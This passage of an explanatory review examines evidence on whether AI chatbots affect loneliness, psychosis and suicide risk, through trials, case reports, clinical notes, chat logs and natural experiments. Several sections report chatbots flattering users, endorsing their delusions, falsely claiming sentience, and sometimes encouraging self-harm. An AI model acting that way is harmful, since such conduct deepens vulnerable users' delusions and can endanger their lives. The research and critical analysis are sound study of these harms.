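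The estimate for loneliness is larger than the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues found for leaving Facebook, but this doesn't show that AI assistants are more harmful. The Facebook figure is for emotional state, and a change of a tenth of an SD in loneliness doesn't correspond to any fixed change in happiness or anxiety. The trials also involved different people and different periods, with 13 extra days without AI in one and five extra weeks without Facebook in the other. Zhao and colleagues also measured emotional state, using questions from an earlier Facebook experiment. At follow-up, they estimated an improvement of 0.08 SD, with an interval of about −0.07 to 0.22, which is compatible with no effect and with an effect three times as large as the Facebook estimate.

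### Asking a person instead

About 84% of these users said that productivity was their most frequent reason for using ChatGPT, and a fifth had never used AI socially. Only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Giving up AI therefore removed little intimate conversation, but people still became less lonely.

Displacement could explain this. Suppose a man whose sauce has split asks ChatGPT how to rescue it instead of phoning his mother, who would have answered and then told him about her week. He misses that conversation, even though the chatbot gave him a good answer and did not flatter him, persuade him of anything or become his friend.

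The contingent reply still matters here because it makes the chatbot useful. A cookbook can't answer a question about this particular sauce. This differs from the usual fear about interactivity, that the replies themselves mislead people or make them dependent. A search engine could displace some of the same phone calls, and a less sycophantic chatbot might displace just as many.

People's own accounts give this explanation some support. When Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the answers described an improvement, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% a worse or mixed experience. In 7.7%, people explicitly said they had turned to others for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as recipes from relatives or ideas from colleagues. Slightly more answers, 9.2%, mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions,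 so displaced requests are probably only part of the explanation.

The researchers also found that increased socialising after one week was linked to lower loneliness at the end. The estimated path through time spent socialising was small, at 0.025 SD, and the path through satisfaction with social contact was 0.054 SD. These analyses were exploratory, and nobody randomised how much people socialised, so beginning to feel less lonely may have led people to socialise more.

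AI could also have the opposite effect, by helping people finish work sooner so they have more time for friends. Participants did not work significantly longer without AI, so there is no sign that it had been saving them working time. But the trial measured working time rather than output, so people may have got less done without AI.

The effect was larger among people who had opened their ChatGPT accounts earlier, but the number of minutes they spent with AI each day made no detectable difference. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes a bigger part of people's routines over time. Minutes may also be a poor measure of displacement, since a ten-second question can replace a half-hour phone call. Both findings are uncertain. People chose when to open an account, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. Participants also estimated their own daily minutes, and errors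 in those estimates would make a real relationship harder to detect.

Zhang and colleagues also linked companion use on Character.AI to less time with other people, but their observational data could not establish which came first. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy did not reduce time with others. Chatting could still have taken time from friends, because people in both groups had the same number of conversations with a chatbot, so any such effect would have occurred in both.

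### Stopping is not starting in reverse

Suppose the student scored 45 for loneliness before installing the chatbot, and a year of using it raised the score to 50. Deleting the app might not bring the score back to 45. If classmates have stopped calling in the meantime, the student could stay at 50, or rise to 54 on the first nights without the chatbot. Or the student might start working in the library with other people, which the student never did before getting the chatbot, and drop to 42. Starting raised loneliness by 5 points in every case, but stopping could raise it by 4, lower it by 8 or leave it unchanged.

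The follow-up by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this problem arises in practice. If loneliness depended only on whether people currently had AI, the difference between the groups should have faded once both could use it again, but it was still there two weeks later. People in the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the controls were, but usage records from those who shared them showed no significant difference. The break may have restored lasting habits, such as asking a colleague for help.

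Trials that start people on a chatbot also recruit different people from trials that ask users to stop. Someone who has never felt the need for a companion app may respond to one differently from someone who has used it for years. About 2,900 of the 7,900 ChatGPT users screened for the AI trial were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Those who refused may include the people who rely on it most, and two weeks without it could have been much worse for them.

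So the fall in loneliness after stopping doesn't prove that ChatGPT had made these people lonelier. The null result for three weeks of Replika also doesn't show that someone who has confided in it every night for three years would be unaffected by giving it up.

### The people trials leave out

Researchers often exclude the people there is most concern about. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* describes a trial of a chatbot for relationship problems. The researchers excluded anyone who reported recent thoughts of self-harm or suicide, domestic violence or frequent emotional abuse, and gave them links to support services. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis of treatments for depression and anxiety, excluded people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders.

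These exclusions protect participants but limit what the results can show. Suppose 2% of users are at high risk, and a chatbot raises their chance of a crisis in a given month from 2% to 4% without affecting anyone else. A trial that screens them out would find no effect even with a million participants. Recruiting more people helps detect harms that are rare among participants, but not harms that occur only in the people excluded. Combining many trials with the same exclusions doesn't help either.

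Excluding suicidal people from trials could also hide a benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Neither these reports nor a death after long conversations with a chatbot can establish what would have happened without the chatbot. But if some of these users are right, such trials would miss the chatbot's most important effect.

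Harm can also go unrecorded among the people who do take part. In *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies of chatbots built for mental health and found that few monitored adverse events systematically. The gap is wider for general-purpose chatbots and companions. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) found no study that followed young people over time to see how talking to chatbots affected their risk of suicide or whether they sought help.

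## Rare and severe harms: case reports, clinical records and chat logs

The chatbot trials tracked outcomes such as loneliness and mood, usually in a few hundred or a few thousand people for a few weeks. Psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality through delusions or hallucinations, is so rare that most trials of that size would include no new cases. If 27 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, which is in line with international estimates, we would expect about 0.04 first episodes among the 2,028 people in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. About one such trial in 24 would include at least one case, or about one in eight if the chatbot tripled the risk.

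Measuring loneliness is also a poor way to detect psychosis, because someone who comes to believe that a chatbot is a divine being with a message for them may feel less lonely. A chatbot could also comfort most of its users and push a few towards suicide, and the average would show only an improvement.

Most evidence on severe harm therefore starts with people who have already come to harm. It captures rare cases but usually leaves out people who used chatbots just as much and stayed well.

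### Case reports

Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and a colleague noticed chatbots validating some patients' delusions, according to Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*. Morrin's team then studied cases reported in the news. Morrin told Scientific American, for its article *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that an agreeable chatbot can become "a sort of echo chamber for one". An early version of the team's paper, *Delusions by design*, covered 17 cases. *The Lancet Psychiatry* published the final version, which drew on 20 media reports, in March 2026. In that version, the team concluded that chatbots can encourage delusional thinking, though possibly only in people already vulnerable to psychosis, according to the news article *First major study on ‘AI psychosis’ suggests chatbots can encourage delusions*.

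News reports leave out heavy users who are fine and people who became delusional without a chatbot. Finding out whether delusions are more common among heavy users requires counting both groups, so 2,000 such reports would not answer the question any better than 20. The reports also cannot show that only vulnerable people are affected.

Doctors' case reports contain more medical detail, which often reveals other possible causes. American psychiatrists described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and told her she was not crazy. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescription stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as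 one of several influences on the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and worsening mental state, rather than as the primary cause.

Even when a case has no obvious alternative cause, the timing may be a coincidence. One report from August 2026 describes a man in his twenties who developed delusions after using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis. Neither he nor anyone in his family had a history of mental illness. But first episodes of psychosis typically occur in the late teens and twenties, by definition in people who have not had one before, and many of these people have no affected relative. One would therefore expect the same report whether the chatbot caused the delusions or the illness happened to begin while he was writing his thesis.

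Case reports are still useful. A single chat log can show that a chatbot has endorsed a delusion, and it can suggest mechanisms such as the amplification spiral. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that this evidence can generate hypotheses but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

Counting cases at one hospital has a similar limit. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of "AI psychosis" cases at one large medical centre were in people having their first episode. This might mean that chatbots affect people most at that stage, but it depends on how common first episodes were among the centre's other patients with psychosis. The 61% would be striking if that share was 20%, but not if it was 60%. Even a large gap could arise because first-episode patients are younger and use chatbots more, or because doctors ask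 more questions about recent events when an illness is new.

### Searching the notes of 54,000 patients

Aarhus University's *New research* (2026) describes a study of all 53,974 people who had contact with a psychiatric service in Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched their 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

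The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and discussed disagreements. They judged that the notes of 38 patients were compatible with harm from a chatbot. The harm involved delusions in 11 patients, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five, with fewer than five patients in each of the other categories. The researchers also found 32 patients who seemed to be using chatbots constructively, for example to learn about their illness or for company, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

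The broad category "compatible with harm" includes patients whose delusions were *about* a chatbot and patients who had asked one about suicide methods. Either kind of patient might have been just as ill without the chatbot.

The 38 patients are about 7 in every 10,000, but this is not the rate of harm, because nobody asked the patients systematically about chatbots. Chatbot use was recorded only if it came up and a clinician wrote it down. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for mental health, though the respondents were members of the general public or chatbot users. If a quarter of the Danish patients had done so, that would be about 13,500 people, and fewer than 1% of that number had chatbot use mentioned in their notes. The search would also have missed notes that mentioned only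 Replika or "an AI".

The study has no comparison group, because the patients without a relevant note are a mixture of people who never used a chatbot and people whose use nobody recorded. Harm will also be overrepresented among the 126 patients with a note, because a clinician is more likely to write about a chatbot that a patient believes is sending secret messages than about one that helps with recipes. Notes that mentioned possible harm became more common over time, but that would also happen if more patients were using chatbots or more clinicians had heard of the problem.

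Søren Dinesen Østergaard, one of the researchers, urges people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or another serious psychiatric condition to be cautious with chatbots, according to Aarhus University. The university's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* reports that he has received many messages since 2023 from users and especially from their relatives. His advice is reasonable as a precaution, since a severe episode can ruin a life. But according to the study, the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, because nobody knows what would have happened to these patients without a chatbot. Some of the 32 who seemed to benefit might also lose something by stopping chatbot use.

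### Chat logs from 19 people

Clinical notes rarely record what the chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from 19 people, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. Some of the participants responded to a survey seeking volunteers to help study whether chatbots can unintentionally cause harm. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, or through journalists who had written about their cases. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

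They defined 28 kinds of message and used a language model to search for each. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and more than 70% were sycophantic in some way. One user came to believe he had invented faster-than-light travel, and the chatbot compared him to Einstein. Another, who had started out writing a screenplay, fell in love with a character the chatbot was playing.

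The logs also show the chatbot failing in ways that are serious whatever caused the delusions. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the person to help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 people died by suicide.

It is harder to say whether the chatbots' behaviour was unusual. The definition of sycophancy included summarising what the user had just said, which accounted for 36% of the chatbot's messages and is common in ordinary conversations. Without logs from similar people who did not become delusional, nobody can tell whether 70% is high. The percentage is also likely to be somewhat inflated, because in a check of messages that the language model had marked, most human raters agreed with it only about two thirds of the time. One person wrote or received 31% of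 all the messages, so totals across the collection partly describe that one case.

Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romance may have kept people talking, but also that people may have been more likely to become romantic when they were going to talk for hours anyway.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the order of the messages from the same 19 people to study who influenced whom. In its statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this influence fades with every turn. A version in which the chatbot could influence the user fitted the logs much better than one in which it could not. The user's influence on the chatbot was stronger at first but faded faster, so after about two turns the chatbot's influence on the user was larger. On average, the chatbot's earlier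 messages raised the odds of a delusional next message from the user by about 46%.

This kind of evidence is called Granger causality. One series of events "Granger-causes" a second if knowing the first improves predictions of the second beyond what the second's own past allows. Despite the name, this does not establish causation. Suppose a man who has not slept for two nights writes that he keeps noticing the number 11, which the software does not count as a delusion. The chatbot replies that 11 is a sign, and an hour later he writes that he has been chosen. The chatbot's delusional message came first and helps predict his, but his lack of sleep might have led him to the same belief anyway.

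The result is therefore good evidence that delusional messages from the chatbot tended to precede delusional messages from these users, but weaker evidence that the chatbot's messages caused the users' messages. The 19 people were in the study because their conversations had gone badly, so the result provides little evidence about users in general.

### Young adults at higher risk of psychosis

A survey can include people who are well. Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, analysed survey responses from 952 Americans aged 18 to 25, collected in July 2025. They used a standard questionnaire to screen for possible early symptoms of psychosis. More than a quarter of respondents scored above the threshold, far more than will ever develop psychosis.

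People who had used generative AI scored about the same on the questionnaire as people who had not. But among users, those at elevated risk were more likely than the others to use chatbots several times a day (22% versus 10%) and to see AI as a therapist (46% versus 22%). They were not significantly more likely to have sessions longer than half an hour.

This pattern could produce a false dose-response relation like the one in the earlier example of a million users. Of the people who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of those who used them less. Suppose that people at elevated risk are ten times as likely as the others to have a psychotic episode, and that chatbots have no effect. The rate among frequent users would still be higher:

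(0.47 × 10 + 0.53) ÷ (0.26 × 10 + 0.74) ≈ 1.6

A study that found 1.6 times as many episodes among frequent users would therefore not be evidence of harm. The difference in risk measured by this questionnaire could by itself produce a ratio of up to about 1.8, if only people at elevated risk ever had episodes. A much larger ratio would be harder to explain by selection, although frequent users might also differ in ways the questionnaire misses.

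Buck and Maheux also asked about beliefs involving AI. Among users at elevated risk, 17% agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them, compared with 3% of other users. But people who already suspect that others are against them are likely to score highly on both questionnaires, and to discuss their suspicions with a chatbot. Some items may also reflect politics more than psychosis, since even in the low-risk group, 15% agreed that AI is at its core an attempt by powerful people to control the world. The survey suggests that many young adults discuss such ideas with chatbots, but Buck and Maheux say it can't show whether the conversations help or harm them.

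### How many crises would happen anyway?

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had about 1.2 billion weekly users. If they have first psychotic episodes at the rate assumed above, the expected number in a year is:

1,200,000,000 × 27 ÷ 100,000 = 324,000

That is almost 900 a day, even if chatbots have no effect. Nearly all of these people would have used ChatGPT in the weeks before they became ill, because they are regular users. Many would probably have talked to it about their strange new ideas, and some would have received an agreeable reply. Thousands of sincere and accurate case reports could therefore exist even if chatbots caused no extra cases of psychosis.

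An excess would mean more episodes than *these users* would have had without chatbots. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, there would be about 356,000 episodes a year, including 32,400 extra ones. This would be a serious public health problem, but a comparison with the world average could not reveal it. If the true background rate were 30 per 100,000 instead of 27, the expected number would rise by 36,000, more than the whole effect. Rates vary widely by age and place, and chatbot users are not a random sample of the world's population. Researchers would have to compare users with people of the same age, in the same area and with similar risk factors.

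The excess might also be confined to a small group. If heavy engagement doubled the risk for 1% of users, they would have 3,240 extra episodes a year, but the total for all users would rise by only 1%.

OpenAI has published its own estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), its software detected the following in a typical week:

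| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number among 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

The numbers in the last column assume that the shares from October 2025 still apply. The figure of 840,000 is not comparable to the roughly 6,200 first episodes expected in a week, because OpenAI's estimate also includes mania and people who have been ill for years, and it can count the same person every week.

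It also includes false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 50 in every 100,000 users really show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that the software detects 40 of them and wrongly flags 30 of the other 99,950. It would flag 70 people, or 0.07%, and 43% of them would be false alarms, even though it wrongly flags only about 3 in every 10,000 people who show no such signs.

OpenAI's figures show that a very large number of people may be talking to ChatGPT during a crisis, so its replies matter whether or not it caused the crisis. The figures don't show whether crises are more common among ChatGPT users, because there is no matching figure for people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI also estimates that an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. This estimate measures the quality of the replies, not whether fewer users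 became ill, and the clinicians who rated the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Comparing patients with people who stayed well

A case-control study starts with people who have an illness and compares their past with that of similar people who do not have it. This design suits rare outcomes because researchers do not have to follow a million users and wait for a few hundred to become ill.

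Suppose researchers recruit 400 people with a first psychotic episode and 800 people of the same age and sex from the same neighbourhoods. They then find out who used a chatbot heavily in the year before the patients became ill.

| | Heavy use | Light or no use |
|---|---|---|
| 400 patients | 80 | 320 |
| 800 comparison participants | 80 | 720 |

The odds of heavy use are 80 to 320 among the patients and 80 to 720 among the others. Dividing one by the other gives an odds ratio:

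(80 ÷ 320) ÷ (80 ÷ 720) = 2.25

For a rare illness, this is close to the ratio of the risks, so heavy users would be about 2.25 times as likely to have an episode. In the calculation based on Buck and Maheux's survey, selection could not explain a ratio this large, but differences in drug use, isolation or a family history of psychosis could still account for part of it. Researchers would need to measure these differences, preferably using records made before anyone became ill.

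Relying on memory can also bias the comparison. After a breakdown, patients and their families search for an explanation, and those who have read about "AI psychosis" may remember more chatbot use than people who have had no reason to think about it. Usage records would avoid this bias, but healthy people who agree to share their chat logs may have less to hide than those who refuse. The comparison group would then seem to use chatbots less than healthy people in general do.

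Timing matters most, since psychosis often begins with months of milder symptoms, such as suspicion or withdrawal from friends, and a person in that state may turn to a chatbot *because* they are becoming ill. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only chatbot use before the first symptoms, but they would then exclude any harm that chatbots do by making mild symptoms severe.

### Comparing a person's own weeks

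Even a carefully chosen comparison group may be less vulnerable in ways that nobody measured. Self-controlled studies avoid this problem by comparing each person with themselves. They test whether episodes start more often in a person's heavy-use weeks than in their other weeks.

Suppose that 200 people each had an episode during a 50-week period, and that each used a chatbot heavily in 10 of those weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about a fifth of the episodes, or 40, would start in heavy-use weeks. Suppose that 80 did:

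- In heavy-use weeks, there were 80 episodes in 2,000 weeks, or 4%.
- In other weeks, there were 120 episodes in 8,000 weeks, or 1.5%.

Episodes were 2.7 times as likely to start in a heavy-use week as in other weeks. As in repeated surveys of the same people, each person is compared with themselves, so a fixed vulnerability such as genetic risk cannot explain the difference, even if nobody measured it.

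Early illness could still explain a link between heavy chatbot use and an episode, because it changes from week to week. Suppose a woman sleeps only three hours a night during the first two weeks of an episode. She is awake and restless, so she talks to a chatbot until dawn. Her family then takes her to hospital, where the start of the episode is recorded. Her heavy use came just before that recorded start, but the illness caused the use. If this is common, a self-controlled study would find a strong link even if chatbots were harmless.

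Researchers could check for this by comparing chatbot use with other things people do when they can't sleep. If late-night video watching rises just as much before an episode as chatbot use does, a developing illness is the more likely explanation. They could also focus on weeks when people used a chatbot heavily for an outside reason, such as a work deadline, though deadlines also reduce sleep.

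The comparison could also miss some real harm. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If a belief takes three months of conversations to become fixed, the episode might come in a week when the person used the chatbot very little. The study would then associate the episode with light use.

### What timestamps could add

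Records of when each message was sent could help researchers distinguish these possibilities. For example, a man might enter hospital on 20 June convinced that he has discovered a new law of physics. If his logs show that he began writing at four in the morning in mid-May and first mentioned the theory in June, he was probably losing sleep before the delusion took shape. If he kept regular hours until the chatbot called an ordinary physics question a historic breakthrough, and he stopped sleeping that night, the chatbot is a more plausible cause. Neither order of events would prove the cause.

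The existing log research makes little use of this. *The Dynamics of Delusion* counts turns instead of hours, so a reply sent after ten seconds and one sent after a night's sleep both count as one turn later. Only 11 of the 19 people's logs had dates that let Moore and colleagues calculate the period covered. Those periods ranged from just under a year to nearly three years, which may be long enough to include months before the delusions began.

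Researchers would still need to combine chat logs with other records. The logs wouldn't show that a man lay awake without opening the app, so researchers would also want sleep data from a watch or phone, messages to friends and the dates on which relatives first became worried. They would need more than what he typed to judge what he believed, since people also role-play and joke with chatbots.

Moore and colleagues urge companies to share anonymised data on harmful incidents, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Logs from heavy users who stayed well would be just as valuable. At present, nobody outside the companies can tell how often a user stays up all night after a chatbot announces a breakthrough, then loses interest by the end of the week.

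## Outages, bans, model changes and staged launches as tests

Anyone who writes to a chatbot at two in the morning has chosen to, and whatever led to that choice may also explain how they feel the next day. When the chatbot's servers fail at midnight, nobody gets to choose. Researchers can use an event like this as a natural experiment if it meets three conditions:

1. The event changes people's exposure. They use the chatbot less, or it gives them different replies.
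2. Users did not choose the change. Someone who deletes a companion app after falling in love would not count.
3. The event affects the outcome only through the exposure. A ban might fill the news with stories about dangerous chatbots, and those stories could worry people whether or not they lost access.

Usage records can show whether an event changed exposure, and the event's history usually shows whether users chose it. Researchers have to judge whether the event affected people only by changing their exposure. This judgement is often the weak point in studies of chatbots, because people have strong feelings about the event itself.

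| Event | Possible comparison group | Likeliest flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Service outages | The same people at the same hour in other weeks | Annoyance, or switching to another chatbot |
| Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, spring 2023 | People in neighbouring countries | Workarounds |
| Replika's removal of erotic role-play, February 2023 | Replika users without the feature | Grief at the loss |
| GPT-4o's sycophantic update and its rollback, April 2025 | Users of other chatbots over the same days | Publicity, and other changes that month |
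| Withdrawal of GPT-4o, August 2025 and February 2026 | ChatGPT users who preferred other models | Grief at the loss |
| Character.AI's limits on under-18s, November 2025 | Users just over 18 | False ages, or switching to another app |

### Outages and a national ban

*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) uses outages to study learning. It counts how many seconds each interruption listed on OpenAI's status page overlapped with the time a student spent on a question.

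There appears to be no comparable study of loneliness, mood or psychosis. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* examines Reddit discussions of a global ChatGPT outage in December 2024 and describes emotional and practical reliance. But it has no comparison group, and people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to post about it. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely on companion apps, one user describes a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

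A better study would already be collecting daily reports of mood and sleep when an outage began. It could then show whether people went to bed earlier or messaged a friend instead. Like the trial by Zhao and colleagues, it would test the effect of stopping, and only for a few hours.

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT lasted longer. The country's data protection authority blocked the service at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used difference-in-differences to compare more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing software on a given day fell in Italy by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days, about half the normal average of about 2.4%, and then recovered. Developers who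 listed no organisation showed no clear change.

The quick recovery probably reflects workarounds such as virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) estimates that the share of searches about VPNs was 20.6 percentage points higher in Italy over the working week after the ban. The suspension therefore reduced exposure much less than its official length suggests. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses France and Portugal for comparison and also studies what happened when the ban ended, which is a useful check because an effect of losing ChatGPT should reverse when people get it back.

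All three studies are about work, and there appears to be no similar study of mental health. National health statistics would be unlikely to show an effect anyway. OpenAI's economists later classed only about 1.9% of chats as emotional, according to *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). If 5% of Italians used ChatGPT in early 2023 and 2% of those users confided in it, that would be one Italian in a thousand. Even if losing access changed their loneliness by 0.5 SD, the national average would move by only 0.0005 SD.

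### When Replika's companions changed

In February 2023 the same Italian authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject".

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts containing terms linked to mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) before the update to 63 (0.65%) after it. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022. The share also fell after a different Replika update in June 2023. Season and a general dislike of updates are therefore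 poor explanations for the rise in negative posts.

The removal almost certainly upset people. The researchers read 100 posts that their software had classed as sad, and 60 of them linked the sadness to changes in Replika. It is much less clear how many people's mental health got worse. Daily posts rose from 93 to 374, so many of the people posting in February may not have been posting in January. Moderators also put up links to suicide prevention hotlines, which could have prompted more talk of suicide. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their work cannot establish causation. Users on the free version, who never had the feature, are also a doubtful comparison group, because some of them said their companions' personalities had changed too.

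In a follow-up experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 320 users of companion apps to imagine different updates. People who imagined their companion turning cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for people who imagined no change. Adding an option to restore the old companion lowered the score from 51 to 39. The experiment provides causal evidence about how people react to an imagined loss.

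Replika's partial reversal created another possible test. On 24 March 2023 it offered the old version back, but only to people who had joined before 1 February. People who signed up just before that date could be compared with people who signed up just after it, since neither group could have known that the date would matter. Nobody appears to have made this comparison. Its main weakness is that these users had known the old companion for only a few days.

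In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions on which a company changed or withdrew an AI that people used for companionship, and analysed the 19 that had a clear date and enough discussion on Reddit. Their interrupted time series covered 7.1 million posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to allow for wider trends. After a typical event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% (95% interval 0% to 21%), and the odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12% (−1% to 25%). The rise in suicidal expression was larger when users lost something that their relationship with the AI depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation.

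These results partly follow from how the researchers chose the events. They included an event only if users lost access altogether or there was a record of users reacting badly to it. This excluded changes that people welcomed or ignored. The software also classified posts, not people, so the figures could rise because distressed users posted more.

Distress after a loss is also weak evidence of whether the companion had been good for its users, because people can feel worse after losing something harmful, such as cigarettes, or something good, such as a friend who moves away.

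### The same users with different replies

An outage or a ban takes away the whole experience, including the late nights, the habit and the practical help. When a company changes the model behind a chatbot, people can keep using the same app at the same hour and with the same worries, and only the replies differ. A woman who suspects her neighbour might get agreement before the change and a question about her sleep after it. If many users like her became less certain of their suspicions that week, a vulnerability that had stayed the same could not explain the shift.

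The April 2025 update to GPT-4o came close to this kind of test. It made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and OpenAI reversed it within days. A reversal helps identify the update's effects because they should appear with the update and shrink after the rollback, and few other causes would follow the same timetable.

No study seems to have measured users' mental health before, during and after the update. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 reports of harm and finds that most of the problems began between April and September 2025. It mentions the update as a possible reason, along with growing use of chatbots and the addition of memory across conversations to ChatGPT in the same month as the update. An update that lasted only days can't easily explain problems that began over six months. News coverage of the update may also have led people to recognise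 and report harm they would otherwise have attributed to something else.

GPT-4o's withdrawal changed the replies for longer. OpenAI removed it without warning when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. It retired the model in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). The August removal is the better test in one respect, because users had no time to prepare. But many of them felt they had lost somebody. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes one who wrote, "I am in full grief mode today".

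Grief over losing an old model could hide a benefit of the new one. Suppose that GPT-5's replies made users less likely to hold on to false beliefs, but that losing GPT-4o made them miserable for a month. A study that stopped after 14 days would find only harm. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing people who first signed up in the month before the switch with those who signed up in the month after, and following each person for only a few weeks. The later group would have no earlier model to miss. However, a well-publicized launch may attract different kinds of people, and *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) finds that releases also change how Reddit users talk about chatbots.

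Researchers also need to know what changed in the replies. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", and *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such complaints by comparing replies from successive models. As its title suggests, users' impressions can be wrong. A new model usually differs in several ways at once, so even if users' health clearly changed, researchers could not tell whether flattery, factual accuracy or something else was responsible.

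### Limits on under-18s

Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day, then barred them from open-ended conversations on 25 November 2025. As with Australia's social media rule, researchers could compare teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it. Some people leave school or move away from home at around 18, which complicates the comparison.

The difference in exposure between 17- and 18-year-olds may be small. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) notes that it is easy to sign up with a false age, and a 17-year-old who obeys the rule can still talk to a different chatbot. Do and colleagues list the restriction among their events, but they can't separate 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds in their data. No study appears to have compared the mental health of the two groups.

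### The Reddit study of Replika users

Most people start using a companion app without any outside event prompting them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, still tried to estimate the effect of starting. They found Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and treated each person's first post in a Replika forum as the start of use. They compared posts from the year before that date with posts from the year after.

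The study's three control groups were people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about neither. The researchers matched 1,984 Replika users with people in each group who had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress in the year before. They then used difference-in-differences to compare how the groups changed.

Signs of loneliness rose by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points more in Replika users' posts than in the control groups', suicidal expression by 0.6 to 1.4 points more, and signs of depression by 1.3 to 1.8 points more. Replika users also wrote more about other people, which the researchers consider a good sign. The result for anxiety depended on the method. A simple comparison of matched users showed a 20% decrease relative to people who used voice assistants, while difference-in-differences showed no significant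 change. In interviews with 18 users of companion apps, the researchers heard about emotional support and practice for social situations, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal.

Matching on past posts removes some selection by preventing comparisons between people who have written about despair for a year and people who only discuss films. But people chose when to start using Replika, and something must have prompted them. If a man's partner leaves him on Monday and he downloads Replika on Wednesday, his posts from the previous year don't reflect the break-up, and he may well be lonelier in the following year with or without the app. Folk and Dunn's finding that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more suggests that such cases are common.

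Matching can even create a false effect. Suppose that 4% of one woman's posts sound lonely every year. Another woman's figure is normally 2%, but it reaches 4% in a bad year, so the software pairs them. The first woman then starts using Replika, which does nothing, and stays at 4%. The second recovers and returns to 2%. The estimated effect of Replika is

(4 − 4) − (2 − 4) = 2 percentage points

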